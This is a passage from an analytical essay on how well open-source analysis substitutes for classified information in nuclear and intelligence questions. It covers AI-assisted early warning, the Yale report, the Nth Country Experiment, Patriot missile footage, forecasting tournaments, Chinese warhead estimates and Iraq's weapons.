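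They also disagree about international limits. NTI would explore norms, limits or bans, and considers a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons justified until the technology is better understood. Lin expects little from agreements to limit AI because inspectors could not verify them. Software is harder to check than a missile silo, which a satellite can photograph, because a government can easily disguise what the software is for. A public promise to keep people in control may still be worth making even if nobody can verify it, and both NTI and Lin see value in such statements. Lin's objection is strongest where a country would give up a military advantage and would need to know whether its rival had done the same.

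### Is the decisive detail always secret?

Some questions about nuclear weapons depend on details that officials withhold, and none of these methods solves that problem. Other questions do not depend on such details. Governments tend to disclose more about structure than about performance. Structure covers which steps take place, who can stop them and whether one check depends on another. Performance covers how quickly, how often or how accurately something works.

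An argument about structure can sometimes remove the need for a performance figure. One example is the disagreement at the February roundtable about AI and false alarms in early warning. Suppose the present system produces *F* false alarms a year and officers catch a share *h* of them before they reach the leader. The number that get through is *F*(1 − *h*). If AI multiplies the number of false alarms by *k* and changes the share that officers catch to *h*′, it makes things worse when:

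*kF*(1 − *h*′) > *F*(1 − *h*)

*F* appears on both sides and cancels out, so the comparison doesn't depend on its secret value. Suppose AI halves the number of false alarms, but officers trust it so much that they catch 97 per cent of them instead of 99. Then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 per cent of the original number reach the leader instead of 1 per cent, which is 50 per cent more than before.

The analyst still has to know how AI changes the other two figures. Civilian researchers could give volunteers a harmless stand-in task to study how trust in an AI affects how carefully people check, although trained officers might behave differently. The size of the danger also still depends on *F*. With 100 false alarms a year, the number reaching the leader would rise from 1 a year to 1.5. With one false alarm a decade, it would rise from one every 1,000 years to about one every 670, and officials might reasonably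 accept that for a better chance of detecting a real attack.

A system's structure can be secret, as well as its figures. An outsider may not know whether two warning systems are independent or rely on the same software. Since there are only two cases, the analyst can work through both and report whether the conclusion differs.

Some questions are entirely about performance, such as whether an AI tool detects missile launches more reliably than the crews now on duty. Public evidence may leave a range so wide that either answer is possible, and the analyst should say so instead of choosing a figure from the middle. Cleared staff have to run the test that compares the tool with the crews, though civilians can help design it and work out how many trials it needs.

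## How accurate analysis without secret information has been

Analysts who work from open sources seldom learn whether they were right, because the people who know the answer are not allowed to tell them. In a few cases, though, the government later released the answer, an expert with a security clearance assessed the work, or people with and without access to classified information forecast the same events. These cases are the best evidence on how far open analysis can replace secret information, though none is a clean experiment.

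### The Yale study of American forces

In 1951 the CIA hired a group at Yale University to find out what Soviet leaders could learn about American military strength with very little spying. Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the agency's estimates office, describes the project in *The Yale Report*. William Dunham, another historian, recruited 15 people from departments that included classics, English, biology and physics. They used only unclassified printed material and wrote 627 pages in ten weeks.

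The group worked out where some 251 army units were, how combat divisions were organised and how well military aircraft performed. It also identified the navy's first air wing able to deliver an atomic bomb, which the navy had classified as secret.

Kent went over the conclusions quickly and guessed that the report was about 90 per cent correct. Word of his estimate apparently reached President Truman, who told reporters that newspapers and "slick magazines" had revealed 95 per cent of the country's secret information. This claim goes much further than Kent's, because a report can be 90 per cent correct and still contain few secrets. Most of the group's material came from official and semi-official releases. Kent does not describe any line-by-line check of the report, so his 90 per cent is only an impression.

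A physicist in the group estimated that the nuclear stockpile held between 600 and 2,400 bombs, most likely 1,500. About 20 years later, an official with access to the true figures told Kent that this was too high. According to figures the government has since declassified, the stockpile held roughly 440 bombs in 1951, which is below the physicist's entire range.

The official thought the mistake was avoidable. The physicist had missed two published clues, one in a Canadian report on a Soviet spy ring and one in the Atomic Energy Commission's reports to Congress. With these clues and more expertise, he could have come very close to the right answer. But the official already knew the answer and could see which documents mattered, while the physicist had to search a whole library without knowing what he was missing.

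The study also had an unusually easy subject, since the United States published so much about its forces. In 1948, by contrast, American and British intelligence pooled what they knew about Soviet biological and chemical weapons and reported that they knew virtually nothing. The CIA also commissioned a companion study of how Soviet leaders judged American intentions, but found it so disappointing that the agency filed it without circulating it.

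### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from open literature. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever state might get the bomb next. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory expected the project to take a year, but it took three. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records.

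The physicists had to avoid all classified information. The committee overseeing them communicated with them only in writing, so that facial expressions could not reveal whether they were on the right track. They still needed clearances, because any weapon design they produced would be Restricted Data.

By 1967 Dobson and Selden had a design that the laboratory considered credible. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told Dobson that the device would have exploded with a force of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. They did not learn this until after their last briefing at Livermore. They had produced the design without secret information, but they needed someone who had that information to tell them whether the design would work.

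Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since the team's members ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They could use the laboratory's computers and its unclassified library. Their report also discusses "possible security leak[s]" at the laboratory and in the open literature, so they may not have been completely isolated.

Outsiders cannot judge the design because officials have blacked out almost everything about it. Two specialists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote a critique for the original report, but the Nuclear Museum notes that heavy redaction leaves their objections unclear. In *Weekly Document 8*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) has a hunch that a team with more experience and some engineering and chemistry skills would have produced a different result.

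His stronger point is that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the material and assembling the weapon. The experiment's own report estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million in 1960s dollars and need several hundred staff to run. The experiment is therefore good evidence that even in the 1960s secrecy could not keep a plausible design from a few very able physicists, but it does little to show that a terrorist group could build a bomb.

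### Television footage of Patriot missiles

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and crews fired American Patriot missiles to shoot them down. President George H. W. Bush announced during the war that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they engaged. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought this was badly wrong.

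Postol and his colleague George Lewis went through television footage of many of the engagements to see where each Patriot exploded, whether the Scud kept falling and whether something then exploded on the ground. In April 1992 Postol told a congressional committee that the success rate could be far below 10 per cent, possibly zero.

Critics objected that news cameras were too slow to show whether a Patriot hit a Scud. American television recorded 30 frames a second, so two missiles approaching each other at 3 km a second would get 100 metres closer between frames. However, Postol and Lewis relied heavily on what happened after the attempted interception, which a slow camera can record. A panel of physicists reviewed the dispute later in the 1990s and did not accept the main technical objections to their method.

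The footage showed many Scuds continuing towards the ground, which was strong evidence against a success rate of 41 in 42. It was less reliable for estimating the exact rate, because the cameras missed some engagements and the tapes did not always show whether a warhead had survived.

The army had better access but did not settle the question either. By April 1992 it had lowered its claimed success rate to about 70 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent in Israel. Later that year, what is now the Government Accountability Office found that only about 9 per cent of engagements were backed by the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead. The army had collected too little data during the war to tell whether the other engagements had succeeded.

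Postol had published his criticism in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 1991–92. Defence investigators then told him that the article contained classified information and that he should not discuss it in public. He replied that he had used only public sources. Because Postol held a clearance, the accusation was more dangerous for him than for an uncleared author, and it was harder for him to prove where he had learned something. The accusation had no bearing on whether he was right, because officials can classify mistaken statements too.

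### The claim that amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30 per cent

Forecasting should allow a fairer test, because people with and without secret information can predict the same event and the outcome shows who was more accurate. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won with thousands of volunteers. It called the most accurate of them "superforecasters".

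A claim soon spread that the best amateurs did better than professional intelligence officers with access to classified information, by 30 per cent according to the Long Now Foundation's (2015) summary of a talk by Tetlock. If that were true and the comparison fair, secret information would seem to be worth very little.

#### How the forecasts were scored

The tournament used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose Ann gives an 80 per cent chance to an election being postponed and Ben gives it 75 per cent. If it is postponed, Ann scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. Ann's score is 36 per cent lower, although the forecasts were only five points apart. If the election goes ahead, Ann scores 0.64 and Ben 0.5625, so Ben does better. Only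 an average over many questions is a useful measure of skill.

A forecaster who is "30 per cent better" on this measure is therefore not right 30 per cent more often.

#### What the study compared

Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and his colleagues compared the project with a prediction market on the intelligence agencies' classified network, where traders bought and sold shares that paid out if an event happened. If a share that pays 100 points costs 60, the price implies that the event has about a 60 per cent chance of happening. The classified market collected an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people over its lifetime, according to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*.

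The comparison covered 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The Good Judgment Project's best method had an average score of about 0.15, and the classified market scored about 0.23. Lower scores are better, so the project was 34.7 per cent more accurate.

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research re-examined this result in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. Leech and Yagudin (2022) point out that the result depended heavily on how the project combined its volunteers' forecasts:

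| How the project combined its forecasts | Accuracy compared with the classified market |
|---|---|
| Best statistical method | 34.7 per cent better |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| Simple average | Notably worse |

The best method gave more weight to forecasters with a good record and then moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1, because forecasters often know different things. If many people each say 70 per cent for partly different reasons, their combined evidence may justify a higher probability. One way to make this adjustment is to square the odds. A forecast of 70 per cent has odds of 7 to 3, which become 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent. If the event then happens, the Brier score improves from 0.09 to about 0.024 without any new information.

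Nobody applied this statistical method to the analysts' forecasts. When both sides used a prediction market, the outsiders' advantage almost disappeared, which suggests that much of the gap may have come from the method. Goldstein and his colleagues also chose the best method after seeing the results, which makes it look better, though they replied that several of the project's other methods performed within 2 per cent of it.

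The way they averaged scores may have helped the project too. They took the mean of each question's daily scores, which has an odd effect when an event can close a question early. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a coup tonight and no chance after that, and the question runs for ten days. If the coup happens, the question closes and tonight's forecast makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, tonight's forecast counts for only a tenth. The expected effect of a forecast *p* on the score is:

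0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × *p*²/10

This is lowest when *p* is about 0.53, so the forecaster does best by claiming 53 per cent for something with a 10 per cent chance. Leech and Yagudin note that the tournament rewarded the project's survey forecasters under this rule, while both markets used a different one. Therefore, only the survey forecasters had a reason to adapt to it.

#### Who was on each side

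The comparison did not test superforecasters on their own. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, acknowledge that the project's winning forecasts came from a mixture of ordinary volunteers and superforecasters. They have no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst. The 30 per cent figure also seems to predate the study's results. David Ignatius published it in the *Washington Post* on 1 November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed.

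It is also unclear how expert the analysts were on the questions they answered. Christian Ruhl, who has co-written a paper on government forecasting, said in the discussion of Leech and Yagudin's article that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble. He added that a classified market struggles to attract enough traders. He also said that people tend to trust secret information more than they should, which was part of what Ellsberg warned Kissinger about.

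Good Judgment's methods did outperform the classified market, which would have been useful to know for an agency choosing between the two systems as they stood. But the result cannot show how much the classified information helped, because the two groups differed in members, incentives and statistical methods as well as access. To measure that, researchers would have to give classified files to a random half of a group of cleared forecasters and combine both halves' forecasts in the same way. No one appears to have published such a test.

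Leech and Yagudin found only one study, then unpublished, that compared a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts. The forecasters' advantage was about 3 per cent.

#### Intelligence reports and the classified market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports with those of a prediction market. Both the reports and the market drew on secret information. The reports used phrases such as "it is likely that", so five analysts who had not written the reports turned the phrases into percentages. The market's forecasts were more accurate. On average, reading the reports did not make the five analysts' own forecasts more accurate.

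Mandel (2019) replied in *Too soon to tell* that the evidence did not yet justify this conclusion. One of his objections was that people in the market chose which questions to answer, so they could avoid those they knew little about. He also found that the better readers were at forecasting, the more accurate the forecasts they tended to extract from the reports. The test may therefore have measured the five readers' forecasting skill as much as the accuracy of the reports.

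The agencies made little use of the market, and its funding ended in 2020. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, one of whom thought that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. Sixty per cent of the interviewees gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic politics as a reason for its limited use, and 56 per cent to a lack of interest in numerical probabilities. Officials may ignore outside analysts with good records for the same reasons.

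### The claim of 3,000 Chinese warheads

In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, drew attention to China's tunnels for nuclear missiles. He and his students had spent about three years collecting satellite images, Chinese military writings, blog posts and television programmes. Chinese media had reported about 5,000 km of tunnels. Karber suggested China might have as many as 3,000 warheads, while most public estimates were in the low hundreds.

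The tunnels were real, and the students had gathered a lot of material on them. The mistake was to infer the number of warheads from the size of the network. A country with few missiles has good reason to dig long tunnels to hide the missiles' locations from an attacker.

Other open analysts quickly challenged the number. By public estimates, China had produced only enough plutonium for hundreds of warheads. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced the high figure to internet posts from the 1990s that had no reliable source. In 2020 the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 200s. The Federation of American Scientists' estimate for 2026, after years of rapid growth, is still only about 620.

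The Yale physicist's estimate and Karber's were both too high, and both concerned warheads that nobody outside government could see. Karber's was much further from the evidence, because he had no reliable way to estimate the number of warheads from the tunnels. But he had published his reasoning, so critics could find the weak step within weeks.

### Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003

Analysts with access to secret information can also make serious errors. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, which the US government sent to look for the weapons, found no militarily significant stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

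Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from a defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who claimed to have worked on mobile laboratories. German intelligence controlled access to him, and the CIA did not question him itself until after the invasion. He later admitted he had made the story up. Secrecy protected his identity, but it also meant that few people who relied on his reports knew how little anyone had checked them.

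Analysts also disagreed about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for enriching uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were probably for artillery rockets. The public version of the October judgment mentioned that some experts disagreed, but not that they included the government's own enrichment specialists, so outsiders could not tell how serious the objection was. David Albright, a physicist at a private institute, had publicised doubts about the tubes in September, and United Nations inspectors reached a similar view in early 2003.

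This does not show that open analysts would have done better overall. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London also concluded in its own September 2002 assessment that Iraq probably had chemical and biological weapons. The inspectors who doubted the nuclear claims had visited the sites, so they were not relying on open sources alone. The agencies trusted some bad secret information too much in 2002, but before the 1991 war they had too little of it, and inspectors later discovered a nuclear programme much larger than Western intelligence had realised.

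### Which cases people remember

All these cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose 100 outsiders each try to estimate a secret number and each has a 10 per cent chance of coming close. About ten will succeed, and readers will hear much more about them than about the other 90. A bad estimate usually becomes well known only if it was alarming, as Karber's was.

The public record of intelligence agencies is skewed towards failures, because their successes often stay secret while their failures lead to public inquiries. Friedman and Zeckhauser write in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that US agencies do not systematically check the accuracy of their estimates. Without such checks, nobody can say whether failures like the Iraq weapons assessment are typical. A Canadian study that scored a large set of intelligence forecasts gave grounds for "cautious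 optimism", according to the Canadian policy magazine *Policy Options*.

People also exaggerate stories as they repeat them. Kent's guess about one report became Truman's claim about the nation's secrets, and a comparison of two forecasting systems became a story about amateurs beating spies.

### Where open analysis has worked

Open analysis has done best on things that are visible or that many people have to write about, such as military units, aircraft and missile sites, and on questions that depend on published science. It has also been good at disproving bold official claims. A few dozen clear failures on film would have been enough for Postol to show that the claimed success rate of 41 out of 42 was wrong, even if he did not know the true rate.

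Analysis without secret information has been least accurate on hidden quantities. An outsider can estimate a stockpile from production data, but a missing document can make the whole estimated range too high or too low. Estimates are even less accurate when the visible evidence is only loosely related to the hidden number. Outsiders have also struggled to judge the intentions of closed governments, although agencies with secret sources have too, as in the case of Iraq.

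On short-term political questions, large groups of outsiders can forecast about as accurately as analysts with access to classified information, and perhaps more accurately with good statistical methods. But those questions had clear answers within months, so forecasters could learn from their scores. They cannot learn this way from a question such as whether a terrorist group will use AI to develop a biological weapon in the next decade. The relevant evidence may also be a single intercepted message that public sources could not replace.
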